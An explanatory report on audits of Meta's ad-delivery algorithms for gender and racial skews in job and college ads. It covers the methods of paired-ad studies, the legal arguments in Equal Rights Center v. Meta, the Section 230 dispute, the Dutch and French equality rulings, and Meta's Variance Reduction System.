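No replication of either study seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The results were fairly stable across several lists, but the same three researchers ran every test. Another team might choose different pairs, write the ads differently or find a mistake in the data.

Others have replicated the earlier finding that Facebook shows ads for different occupations to different audiences. Imana and colleagues note that AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, did so with European users. This supports the broader claim that an ad's content affects who sees it, but it doesn't test whether two employers' ads for the same job reach different audiences.

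The closest later work on Meta is a 2025 study in which Imana and colleagues again used ads for Arizona State and Colorado State, along with ads for a hair product, golf, insurance and financial products. In all 18 tests of race without Meta's VRS adjustments, the Black share of the audience differed by more than 10 percentage points from their estimate for the eligible audience. But they compared each ad with a copy that had VRS turned on, not with an ad for a for-profit college. Prices and competition could account for some of those differences, so the results don't confirm a link to enrollment.

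*Auditing Google Ad Delivery Optimization for Gender-Based Discrimination in Job Advertisements* (Wu, 2025) reports 61 experiments on Google's network of websites and apps. The audience was 63% male when ads could appear anywhere on the network, but 50% male when they appeared only on YouTube's website. Changing the gender implied by the picture had no consistent effect. The main finding concerns where the ads appeared, not which employer placed them.

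Another team could repeat the central tests cheaply. The nine Facebook runs with the conversion goal required 18 ads, or $900 at the original budget, and the six neutral college tests that used media markets required 12 ads, or $600. The greater burden is preparing audiences and finding suitable pairs, which took several months for the job study. Meta now applies VRS to employment ads, so repeating the job test would measure a changed system. The college test would be easier to reproduce faithfully if education ads are still outside VRS, and testing new pairs of schools would add more evidence than rerunning the original three.

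## Other explanations for a matching skew, and how to check them

Facebook showed the Instacart ad to relatively more women than the Domino's ad, as Imana and colleagues had predicted from the gender makeup of the two workforces. Paired ads like these are good evidence that the delivery system caused the difference between the audiences. They are much weaker evidence that it did so because it had learned from a past disparity, since the system could treat two ads differently for many other reasons.

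In their college study, Imana and colleagues attribute the skew to Meta's algorithms and also write that platforms perpetuate "historical racial biases associated with the schools".

### How often two ads reach different people

Marketing researchers call the same effect "divergent delivery" and mostly treat it as a nuisance. An advertiser can run a split test, or A/B test, to find out which of two ads works better. Meta randomly assigns each person to be eligible for only one of the ads. The two eligible groups are alike, but the delivery system still chooses who within each group sees the ad.

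*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 such tests. It compared the people who saw each version on gender, age and other characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarize a person when it ranks ads. If the audiences had matched, about 5% of comparisons would have been statistically significant, but 25% were. In 22% of comparisons, the difference exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. For a characteristic that half of all people share, such as being male, that is a gap of 10 percentage points.

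They also checked 3,204 tests that compare people eligible for an ad with a control group that cannot see it. Both groups go through the same delivery process, and only 0.16% of the differences were that large. So the random assignment worked, and the imbalance in the split tests arose during delivery. Four of the five researchers work for Meta at least part time, and they describe the imbalance as intentional, because advertisers want to know how each version performs with the audience Meta would normally find for it. There is little dispute that Meta's system can send two ads to different people.

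Many of those split tests compared different budgets, targeting or placements, which would produce different audiences even if the system ignored the ads' content. When Burtch and colleagues kept only tests with identical and very restrictive settings, the imbalance disappeared, although just three tests qualified. They also found no imbalance in 17 similar tests from a two-year period, or in one they set up themselves. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), an experiment on comments beneath social media ads, took similar precautions. Its ads had equal budgets, started together and used the "reach" goal, with a target of one showing per person.

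Auditors could use the same precautions as a check. They would split one list at random and run the same pair of ads on both halves, with ordinary settings on one and restrictive settings on the other. A skew that appeared only with ordinary settings would almost certainly come from the system's predictions. Auditors should also choose the placement themselves. With automatic placement, one ad might run mostly on Instagram and the other on Facebook, and the two apps have different users. The platform would still have caused that skew, but the skew might have little to do with who works for either employer.

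### Meta's argument from relevance

Meta's public explanation is that it shows people the ads most likely to interest them. Each ad slot goes to only one ad, so showing a woman the Domino's ad means not showing her another, perhaps for a job she would prefer. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) asks whether a platform should distribute job ads equally across groups even if one group is much less interested in the job and its members would miss ads they would rather see. The paper also notes that comparisons of hiring outcomes account for qualifications, and comparisons of lending outcomes account for finances. Differences in interest could arguably play a similar role for ads.

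On this view, the driver result could arise without learned prejudice if the system accurately predicted that women prefer Instacart's flexible hours. Both women and employers benefit, since employers pay to reach people who might apply.

*Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation to estimate what equal delivery would cost. The simulated platform has each person's exact chance of clicking. In one scenario, a click on a job ad is worth 1 unit and the best alternative use of the slot is worth 0.03, so the platform shows the job ad to anyone with a click chance above 3%. Men's average chance is 4.8% and women's is 0.5%, though a few people of each gender are much more likely to click. By the paper's formulas, about 16% of men and 2% of women would see the ad, so the audience would be 90% male even though every prediction is correct.

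Forcing the platform to show the ad to equal shares of men and women reduced the total value of the slots by about 4%. Requiring equal click rates among the men and women who saw the ad reduced it by only about 0.01%. Equal delivery therefore lowers total value when groups respond differently, and by much more than some other standards of fairness do.

However, 4% seems modest for removing such an extreme skew. If women were half as likely as men to click, the same formulas would give an audience about 66% male, and equal delivery would cost about 1%. The cost would be higher if people clicked more often overall. Baumann and colleagues also measure the platform's revenue, and assume that users benefit simply from seeing a job ad. Their simulation doesn't test whether equal delivery would displace ads people would find more useful.

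Paired ads rule out part of Meta's explanation. If men are more interested than women in delivery work generally, both driver ads should reach more men, and most of that effect cancels out when the two ads are compared. Meta's explanation works only if men and women also differ in how they compare Domino's with Instacart, or Nvidia with Netflix. Such differences are plausible, and the paired design can't rule them out.

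Aleksandra Korolova, who worked on both studies, told The Intercept that outsiders can't tell whether Meta's algorithms reflect people's true preferences, reproduce biases in historical data, or optimize for clicks instead of the later actions that matter. She put the burden of proof on Meta. This is a good answer to Meta's claim that relevance explains the results, because Meta has the data to show it and has not published them. But if auditors, as outsiders, can't distinguish true preferences from historical bias, they can't conclude that historical bias caused the skew either.

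Meta could test its relevance explanation by showing both driver ads to a random sample of men and women, regardless of predicted interest, and publishing how many in each group clicked and applied. If men and women responded to the two ads in the same proportions, the explanation would fail for that pair. An outside auditor could run a rougher test by showing the ads to a random sample of people in a survey and asking which job they would apply for, though their answers may differ from what they do on Facebook.

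### Familiar brands and different jobs

Black users may know Strayer's name better than white users do. Paired ads don't control for this difference. Imana and colleagues avoided elite schools, but that mainly removes the effect of family ties to a college.

An auditor might be able to remove people's reactions to a brand by using near-invisible images like those in the 2019 study. The auditor could run two ads that look identical to users, with the text "Delivery drivers wanted" and a link to a page listing both employers' vacancies. One ad would contain a Domino's logo and the other an Instacart logo, both 98% transparent. Users couldn't see either logo, so a skew would have to start with software that recognized them. The skew might still reflect Meta's records of how men and women had responded to each brand in the past. Auditors don't seem to have tried this with logos, and Meta's current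 software may handle such images differently.

Differences between the jobs themselves are harder to remove. Imana and colleagues matched the driver jobs on qualifications but not on hours. An auditor could test the effect of hours with a pair of jobs for which flexible hours and a past disparity would produce opposite skews. Suppose a delivery app with flexible hours had mostly male drivers, while a restaurant with fixed shifts had a larger share of women among its drivers. The app's ad should reach relatively more women if women respond more than men to flexible hours, whereas the restaurant's ad should do so if the system reproduces the makeup of the workforces. Such a pair would be difficult to find, but it would test the effect of hours better than several more pairs like Domino's and Instacart.

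### Clicks during the campaign

Even if a platform had no earlier data about two employers, it could create a skew while the ads ran. If more women than men clicked on the Instacart ad in the first few hours, the system might show it to more women for the rest of the day. Paired ads don't rule this out, because each ad collects its own clicks. *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2020) describes a related problem. An algorithm has to learn quickly whether new content engages people, and this could lead to uneven outcomes for a group simply because it has fewer members.

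The college study's balanced lists limit the effect of group size, but neither they nor the fresh audiences prevent learning within a run.

Random early clicks are still a poor explanation for the overall results. At a click rate of 1%, a college ad with 1,900 recipients would get only about 19 clicks, perhaps five of them in the first six hours. If the system had overreacted to random variation in so few clicks, the skews should have gone in both directions, but all 24 differences matched the prediction. Clicks during the campaign could explain such consistency only if the two groups really responded differently to the two schools. The skew would then come from current interest or familiarity, which the system learned from that day's clicks.

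The timing of the skew would help distinguish between these possibilities. If the system had learned an association beforehand, the skew should be present in the first hour. If it learned only from the campaign's clicks, the skew should start near zero and grow. Ali and colleagues saw a skew from the start, but their ads were strongly stereotyped.

Imana and colleagues collected delivery data for the college ads at least once an hour, but their paper reports only final totals. If they kept the hourly counts, they could do this check without buying another ad. They would need to combine tests, because at about 80 recipients an hour, the first three hours of one test could reliably detect only skews of about 11 percentage points or more. The first three hours of all twelve tests with neutral ads could together detect a skew of about 3.3 points, and the average skew in those tests was 4 points.

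An early skew would not prove that a past disparity was the cause, because before the campaign the system could have learned about people's interests or about the kinds of words and pictures in the ad.

### Names, logos and landing pages

Each ad has to identify its employer, so a system could associate the word "Jewelers" with women without any data about who works for Reeds. The resulting skew would match the workforce without being caused by it, and paired ads can't rule this out.

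The auditors kept the ads neutral, and their check with generic headlines suggests that wording didn't cause the skew for the software jobs. Pictures may have more influence than wording. When Ali and colleagues combined a headline and text aimed at men with a picture aimed at women, the ad reached women at the same rate as an ad aimed entirely at women. Even the neutral college ads had different pictures and landing pages.

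An auditor could change one of these at a time to find out which matters. Both ads could link to one page that describes both schools, since sending people who click on a Strayer ad to Colorado State's website would mislead them. If the skew disappeared, the landing pages probably caused it. If it remained, the auditor could replace the logos and photographs with the schools' names in plain type.

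If the skew remained even then, the system would be responding to the names. It might associate "Strayer" with Black users because of the school's students, its past advertising or Black users' current interest in it. An invented employer or school would have none of that history, so an ad for it, like one for a new pizza company, could show whether the system responds to one name or to a whole industry.

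Ads for an invented employer would waste applicants' time, so an auditor could use a newly founded company instead, or link the invented company's ad to a page that explains the test and lists real vacancies.

### How auditors chose the pairs

An auditor could also test many pairs of ads and report only those that matched the prediction. Running the two ads in each pair at the same time doesn't prevent this, and neither does a statistical correction for multiple tests if it covers only the reported pairs.

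In the college study, Imana and colleagues paired schools by rank, which left them little room to pick convenient pairs once they had set their filters. They chose the job pairs by hand, but there is no sign that they discarded pairs with unwelcome results. Selective choice would make the match between skews and workforces look more general than it is, but it could not explain a skew as strong as the one between the Facebook sales ads.

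### Pairs with no gap and pairs with graded gaps

The most useful missing control is a set of pairs of job ads whose workforces have no de-facto skew between them, such as driver ads for two pizza chains with the same share of male drivers. If the system reproduces past disparities, the ads in each pair should reach similar audiences. If logos, brand familiarity or small differences between jobs matter more, the audiences should often differ, but not consistently in one direction.

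Without this control, it is hard to know whether a skew of 4 or 5 percentage points is unusual. It may not be, since more than a fifth of the comparisons by Burtch and colleagues showed differences equivalent to 10 points or more, although many of those tests also varied the settings. With neutral ads, the three college pairs had an average skew of 4 points in the predicted direction. If skews between colleges with equal enrollment had a standard deviation of 5 points around zero, three pairs would average at least 4 points in the predicted direction by luck about 8% of the time. If the standard deviation were 2 points, this would happen less than one time in a thousand. Showing each ad to more people doesn't help here, because it only makes the measurements of those three pairs more precise.

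For colleges, a good control would pair a for-profit school with a public one that has the same share of Black students. If the for-profit school's ad still reached relatively more Black users, the system would be responding to something about for-profit colleges other than their racial makeup, perhaps their marketing. An auditor could also pair two public colleges with very different shares of Black students.

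Another check would be to compare pairs with small, medium and large gaps. If the system reproduces the gap, the skew should grow with it. The three college pairs show only a hint of this pattern with neutral ads and none with the colleges' own ads. Even a clear pattern across many pairs would not rule out Meta's relevance argument. If women's preferences determine where they work, the employers with the largest workforce gaps should also have the largest differences in who clicks on their ads.

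| Check | Expected if a past disparity is the cause | Expected under a rival explanation | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with no gap | Little or no skew | Job differences, familiarity or cues: skews in either direction | Not in the main text of either study |
| Graded gaps | Larger gap, larger skew | Unrelated cues: no pattern. Present interest: the same pattern | Only three college pairs |
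| Invented employer | No skew specific to that employer | Industry cues: same skew as similar employers | Not in the main text of either study |
| Hourly delivery | Skew from the start | Campaign clicks: skew starts near zero and grows | Data collected for colleges, only totals reported |
| Same landing page | Skew remains if the name identifies the school | Landing-page cues: skew disappears | Not in the main text of either study |
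| Near-invisible logos | Skew remains if software recognizes the logo | Users' reactions to the brand: skew disappears | Only with other pictures, in 2019 |

### Past disparity or present interest

Present interest is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it usually skews the same way as past patterns. An auditor would need an employer where the two differ. For example, a company's drivers might have been 95% male until two years ago, while half of its recent applicants and hires are women. A system that relied on old data would still show this company's ads to a higher proportion of men than a similar company's ads, while a system that followed present interest would not. The tests of DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser had a similar purpose, but the pictures in those ads could also explain the skews.

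Meta could test the role of history more directly by training two versions of a relevance model, one with the records of how people had interacted with Domino's and Instacart and one without. It could then compare their predictions for the same men and women. If the gap between the two ads disappeared without those records, they would be the cause. Meta could then check the accuracy of the original predictions against the responses of a random sample.

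Identifying the cause of a skew would take more work than finding and reducing it. Meta designed its Variance Reduction System to act on differences in an ad's audience whatever their cause, explaining that competition, traffic spikes, chance and demographic patterns are difficult to tell apart.

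## When a reproduced disparity counts as discrimination

A court may not need to know why Facebook showed the Instacart ad to relatively more women. Under some laws, a claimant only has to show that a company's practice disadvantages a protected group. The company must then justify the practice, so it becomes partly responsible for explaining the skew.

A matching skew is still not discrimination by itself. A claimant has to argue something like this:

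1. The platform's system caused the difference between the two audiences.
2. The difference follows gender or race, not people's ability to take up the opportunity.
3. The difference leaves members of one group worse off.
4. The platform has no adequate justification.

A platform could dispute the first premise by blaming advertisers, who choose the goal and the pictures, or users, whose clicks train the model. A test can address most of the objection about advertisers by using paired ads with neutral content and the same settings. The objection about users is stronger, but it explains how the system learned to treat two groups differently and doesn't show that someone else made the decision. It fits better under the fourth premise, as a possible justification.

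### Job requirements under Title VII

Matching the two jobs mainly supports the second premise. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, lets an employer hire by sex, religion or national origin if the trait is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that it is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. For example, a film producer may want a woman for a woman's role. The exception also covers job ads that state such a preference, but it never covers race.

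Imana and colleagues rely on this exception to explain why a test of job ads has to control for qualifications, but the exception covers fewer qualifications than they control for. Nobody has to be male to deliver pizza, so Domino's could not use the exception to justify advertising only to men. A driver's license is an ordinary requirement, and an employer would defend it as related to the job even if more men than women had one. Matching the jobs weakens both defenses, because any requirement the jobs share applies equally to both ads. Matching doesn't answer Meta's argument that men and women are interested in different employers, since interest is not a qualification.

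### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. The claimant has to prove intent, but not hostility. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into its pension plan because women live longer on average. The average was accurate, but the US Supreme Court ruled against the employer because Title VII protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man. By the same reasoning, if a model used gender itself to decide who saw a job ad, an accurate prediction of women's average interest would be a poor defense.

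Intentional discrimination is hard to prove from outside a company. If Meta's models separate men from women only by their behavior, the claimant would need evidence that Meta chose those inputs because they stand in for gender. Showing that a company knew its neutral system had unequal effects is usually not enough.

Disparate impact doesn't require intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose diploma and test requirements excluded more Black workers without measuring their ability to do the jobs. Title VII now divides the burden of proof as follows:

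1. The claimant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer must prove that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

Paired ads are well suited to the first step. At the second step, a prediction that someone will click on an ad is weak evidence that she can do the job. But Meta's business is advertising, and courts do not seem to have settled how "job-related" applies to a company that delivers other employers' ads. At the third step, a claimant could point to Facebook's "reach" goal, which produced smaller skews in the 2021 tests, or to the simulation by Baumann and colleagues, which equalized click rates with almost no loss.

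Another difference is that disparate-impact cases usually compare two groups' chances of getting one opportunity, while the auditor's measure of delivery skew compares two ads. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. In one pair of neutral college ads, the public college's audience was 46.6% Black and 53.1% white. The researchers had targeted equal numbers of each group, so a Black person's chance of seeing the ad was about 88% of a white person's, which would pass. In a pair that used the colleges' own ads, the figures were 42.4% and 57.1%, a ratio of 74%, which would fail.

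The rule was written for hiring and doesn't decide cases, since courts also consider statistical significance. But it shows that a clear skew in delivery can mean a fairly modest disadvantage for a single ad. The single-ad ratio also includes the effects of prices and of who was online, most of which the paired comparison removes.

### Whether federal law reaches the platform

Title VII applies to employers, unions and employment agencies, so a claim against Meta over other companies' job ads has to treat Meta as one of these, most plausibly an employment agency. In December 2022 the group Real Women in Trucking filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. In the cover letter, *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), the group's law firm, Gupta Wessler, asks for an investigation of "systemic gender and age discrimination"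 in Facebook's job advertising. The firm says the charge uses Meta's own data about many employers' ads. Such data show how real campaigns turned out, but without matched pairs they don't rule out differences in qualifications as an explanation.

Federal agencies have since pulled back from enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told them to give such enforcement low priority. The EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring disparate-impact suits, but without the government's help. State and local law therefore matters more than it did when the first audits appeared.

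### Who should hear of a job or course

The moral argument against reproducing a disparity doesn't depend on any statute. Who works or studies somewhere today partly reflects who was excluded in the past. If a platform uses that pattern to decide who hears about the next opening, members of the groups excluded before lose out again. They are also unlikely to complain, because they don't know about the openings they weren't shown.

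Not all sorting is wrong. Luetz (2026), in training slides on European equality law, quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who distinguishes generic discrimination, which is just telling things apart, from treating people differently because they belong to socially distinct groups. Lippert-Rasmussen considers many cases of the second kind wrong, but not all. The dispute over ads is about whether relevance makes this second kind acceptable.

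Platforms reply that showing people relevant ads serves users. Suppose 2% of men and 1% of women would click on an ad for a driving job, and the platform shows it only to men. Of every 1,000 women, ten would have clicked but never see the ad. The other 990 see something else instead, which some of them may prefer. Relevance is a good reason to accept this trade for shoe ads but a weaker one for job ads, because one missed opening can matter more to someone than many slightly better ads do to other people.

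*Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) compares the relevance argument to one the Supreme Court rejected in *Henderson v. United States* (1950). A railroad had defended its segregated dining cars partly by citing limited demand from Black passengers. The Court replied that "it is no answer to the particular passenger who is denied service" that people like him are served on average. Brody, who used to lead the legal team that developed the case against Meta, concludes that low average interest cannot justify steering job or college ads by race or gender.

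The comparison is only partly convincing. The railroad openly sorted passengers by race and refused people who had asked for a seat, whereas nobody asks to see an ad. Because budgets are limited, most of the people an advertiser targets never see the ad. An ad system also has to make some prediction about people on whom it has little data.

The source of the prediction seems to matter more. If a platform shows a woman no ads for driver jobs because she has ignored 20 of them, it is responding to her own choices, but if it shows her none because other women ignored them, it is judging her by her group. Relevance is a much better defense in the first case. A black-box audit finds the same skew in both.

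In a housing case against Meta that settled in 2022, the US government tried to rule out users' individual interests as the cause of a racial disparity in who saw ads. According to the Equal Rights Center's summary of the allegations, government researchers ran 150 housing ads for people living near two towns, one 60% Black and the other 90% white. Ads for each town went disproportionately to the group that predominated there, much as a de-facto-skew test would predict. The government alleged that further tests showed users' expressed interest in either town was not the cause. Because the case settled, no court decided whether those tests were sound.

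### A worse opportunity or a withheld better one

The third premise is that a skew makes someone worse off. In the case of the driver ads, a woman who would have preferred Domino's loses an option if she never hears of the job, and so does a man who would have preferred Instacart. This is true whichever company is the better employer.

A paired test of the college ads can't distinguish steering Black users toward the for-profit college from withholding the public college's ad from them. Suppose an ad with no skew would reach an audience that is 50% Black. If the for-profit college's ad reaches an audience that is 57% Black and the public college's ad reaches one that is 50% Black, Black users get more ads for the for-profit college but lose no information about the public one. If the figures are 50% and 43%, they get no extra for-profit ads but hear less about the public college. The delivery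 skew is 7 percentage points in both cases. An auditor could add a third ad, for a similar college with balanced enrollment, as a rough benchmark.

Withholding is easier to recognize as a harm because the person loses access to something valuable. Steering harms people only if the promoted option is worse and some of them take it. But there are legal precedents for treating steering as discrimination too. In *Hargraves v. Capital City Mortgage* (2000), a federal court in Washington let borrowers pursue a claim of "reverse redlining", in which a lender offers predatory loans in Black neighborhoods rather than refusing to lend there.

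The Equal Rights Center alleges both harms. It argues that for-profit colleges often charge more, spend less on teaching and leave students with more debt. It also cites nearly 24,000 federal fraud complaints against such colleges between the start of 2017 and March 2019. This evidence concerns the sector as a whole and doesn't establish that a particular for-profit college in the study is worse than the public college paired with it. A claimant who relies on steering would need evidence about the colleges whose ads Meta delivered.

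Such evidence could also help Meta. If price or quality affects who clicks, Meta could explain the skew by the same difference in price or quality that makes it harmful.

### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The Equal Rights Center filed its lawsuit in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia on February 11, 2025, on behalf of Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District. Its main evidence about college ads is the 2024 study by Imana and colleagues.

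The suit relies on the D.C. Human Rights Act, which bars a "place of public accommodation" from denying anyone equal enjoyment of its services "wholly or partially" because of race. The Act also prohibits practices that have that effect. The Equal Rights Center argues that Facebook and Instagram are such places, and that personalized ads are a service for which users pay with their data. The claim therefore does not depend on whether Meta is an employment agency.

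The organization also claims that Meta deceived consumers by telling them that it chooses ads for their relevance and value to each person, while delivering college ads partly by race. This claim depends more on how the model works. If Meta chose every ad based on a person's own behavior, the audiences could still differ by race, but the statement about relevance might be true. The organization is asking for a court order to stop the practice and for damages, including punitive damages.

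In April 2025, Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the suit didn't identify a specific enough group of consumers and contained "zero factual allegations" about how many Black users in the District had received such ads. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court denied the request on July 24 (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). She replied that Black users in the District were a sufficient group and that the likelihood of winning was a separate matter.

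Meta also wanted the judge to apply a different part of the Human Rights Act, one that covers ads indicating that a business will refuse someone service. She found that it didn't apply because the Equal Rights Center objected to who received the ads, not to their content.

The judge required the disparate impact claim to allege a specific practice that caused a disparity. She found that the suit did so by alleging that Meta's delivery algorithm steers certain ads to Black users. Meta had also argued that the suit failed to allege an *unjustified* impact. The judge didn't analyze what would count as a justification or who must prove it, so Meta can still make the relevance argument.

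At this stage, a judge must assume that the factual allegations are true and ask whether they would amount to a violation. The judge therefore made no finding that Meta steers college ads by race, and did not assess the study's pairs, sample sizes or statistics. The judge wrote that the complaint contained an "archetypal allegation", so Brody's summary that the court "held this was 'archetypal' discrimination" goes too far.

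If the case proceeds to the evidence stage, Meta can raise the objections that apply to any paired test, such as differences in tuition or in how well people know each college, and point out that the study used voters in North Carolina and Florida, not the District. But the Equal Rights Center could demand internal records that no outside auditor can see, including the model's predictions for Black and white users. Those records could reveal more about the cause of the skew than running another round of ads would.

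The judge ordered Meta to answer the complaint by August 14, 2025, and both sides to propose a schedule by September 2. The July ruling is the latest development reported in *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, by the plaintiff's lawyers, the Washington Lawyers' Committee. No trial, settlement or ruling on the evidence appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

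### The dispute over Section 230

Even if all four premises hold, Meta may be immune. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Meta argued that because the colleges wrote the ads, the suit was trying to hold it liable as the ads' publisher.

Judge Williams disagreed, following an earlier D.C. ruling that the immunity covers only harms that arise from particular third-party content. Neither side had asked her to reject that reading. The Equal Rights Center would have had no complaint about steering if Meta had shown the same college ads evenly, so the alleged harm did not arise from the ads themselves.

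Other courts have given platforms more protection for their algorithms. *Africa: Courts Push Back On Meta's Legal Strategy*, by the campaign organization Global Witness, describes *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), brought by the child of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. The child claimed that Facebook's algorithm had promoted posts that radicalized the killer. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform doesn't lose its immunity by ranking or recommending harmful content.

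The two cases can be reconciled because the posts in *M.P.* would have been harmful whoever saw them, while a college ad is harmless in itself. But Meta can reply that deciding who sees which material is a central part of publishing. If a higher court accepted that argument, Section 230 could protect even a platform that used race to decide who saw an ad. The deception claim is less vulnerable to a Section 230 defense because it concerns Meta's own statements about its system.

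Courts tended to rule against Meta in 2026, though in cases about features that allegedly addict young users, not about ads. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2026) held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims, including claims that Meta had misled the public about safety. WLF's *Massachusetts v. Meta* (2026) sets out the Washington Legal Foundation's earlier argument that the case targeted the publication of other people's speech and that the First Amendment also required dismissal. In August the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that it could not yet hear Meta's appeal in a similar case. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that companies there must wait to appeal until the lower court has finished. That could give claimants time to obtain evidence before an appeals court decides whether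 the platform is immune.

### Decisions in the Netherlands and France

Two European equality bodies have gone further than the D.C. court and found that Meta discriminated. Their evidence was quite different.

| | D.C. Superior Court | Netherlands Institute for Human Rights | Defender of Rights, France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | July 24, 2025 | February 18, 2025 | October 10, 2025 |
| Ads | Colleges | Jobs | Jobs |
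| What the evidence compared | Matched colleges | Different occupations | Different occupations |
| Outcome | Case may proceed | Indirect sex discrimination | Indirect sex discrimination |

Both European cases began with Global Witness, which worked with the women's rights groups Bureau Clara Wichmann and Fondation des Femmes. Global Witness placed ads for real vacancies on Facebook in six countries. Its *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that the ads targeted all adults who lived in or had recently been in each country, and were set to be shown to the people most likely to click. A lawyer for Bureau Clara Wichmann told Anadolu Agency, in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), that the vacancies came from the job site Indeed and that the ads used gender-neutral words and pictures.

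Across the six countries, 90.9% of the people who saw the mechanic ads were men, and 78.6% of those who saw the preschool teacher ads were women. In the Netherlands, according to Ekklesia, the audience was 97% female for a receptionist job and 79% male for a chef job. These skews are far larger than those for the college ads, but they are weaker evidence that Facebook reproduced a particular employer's past disparity. Mechanics and preschool teachers need different training, so the comparison, like the 2019 tests of lumberjacks and cashiers, doesn't rule out differences in qualifications as a cause.

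The gap mattered less because of how European law divides the burden of proof. A seemingly neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Once claimants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to rebut the presumption that it occurred. The claimants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, reports in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that the Dutch institute found that the Global Witness research created this presumption and Meta had failed to refute it. According to the firm, the institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to check its algorithm for stereotyping and counter it, and had not shown that it did so.

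The institute also had some information about the system's inputs. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that Meta acknowledged gender can be one of them. The algorithm also learns from users' clicks, so it could plausibly learn and repeat a stereotype. These facts don't show how much of the 97% female audience came from gender as an input and how much from women's own interest in the job. The institute didn't need to separate the two to reach its conclusion, because Meta had to provide a justification.

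However, a skew alone did not establish discrimination. Global Witness had also found differences by age, but Bureau Clara Wichmann's lawyer says the institute found no age discrimination.

The French Defender of Rights likewise concluded that Facebook's system treats users differently because of their gender. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that the Defender recommended changes within three months. Meta rejected the finding, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). In the Dutch case, it had disputed the institute's jurisdiction. Neither body's decisions bind Meta as a court's would, so the claimants may still have to sue to force a change.

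Using matched employers would strengthen a future European case by removing the defense that men and women have different qualifications. It could also make the measured skew much smaller, because most of the difference between the audiences for mechanic and preschool teacher ads probably comes from the occupation.

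## Testing again after a platform changes its delivery system

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over the delivery of housing ads, and a court approved a settlement six days later. In *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms chose who saw housing ads partly on the basis of characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). An auditor who runs paired ads under the VRS tests the relevance model and the VRS's correction together.

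### How the VRS measures an audience

The VRS compares two shares for each demographic group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the targeted people received in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of this ad's impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences between them:

**Variance = ½ × Σ | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |**

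Suppose an employer targets 100 men and 100 women. Over the past month each man saw 300 ads and each woman saw 200, so the eligible ratio is 60% for men and 40% for women. If men get 75% of the new ad's impressions, the variance is ½ × (15 + 15), or 15%. Meta would have to move 15% of the impressions from men to women to bring the variance to zero.

In this example, zero variance therefore means 60% men rather than an even split, because men see more ads in general. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that the goal should not depend on past ad delivery. She also objects to counting impressions. If an ad reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times, its delivery ratio is 50% for each gender, though 100 times as many men have seen it.

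Meta uses the gender that users report and estimates race with BISG, the method based on surnames and addresses. It calculates the two variances separately, so an ad that reached only Black men and white women, in equal numbers, could have zero variance on both measures even though no Black women saw it.

### Raising and lowering bids

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains how Meta moves the delivery ratio toward the eligible ratio. While an ad runs, the VRS periodically measures the ad's variance. Each time the ad enters an auction, a learned controller decides whether showing it to the user would reduce the imbalance. If so, the VRS multiplies the advertiser's bid by a fixed factor, large enough to lift a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. In one version, the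 VRS can also lower the bid when the user seems to belong to a group that has already seen the ad too often.

The controller receives a numerical summary of each person's behavior, but not their gender or race. Meta builds the summary from click data after removing demographic inputs. In a two-week test on Meta's live system, the version of the controller that could both raise and lower bids cut the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for estimated race. This was possible only because behavior reveals a good deal about gender and race. A relevance model with similar inputs could therefore also separate the groups without demographic labels, which supports one step in the reasoning from a past disparity to a prediction.

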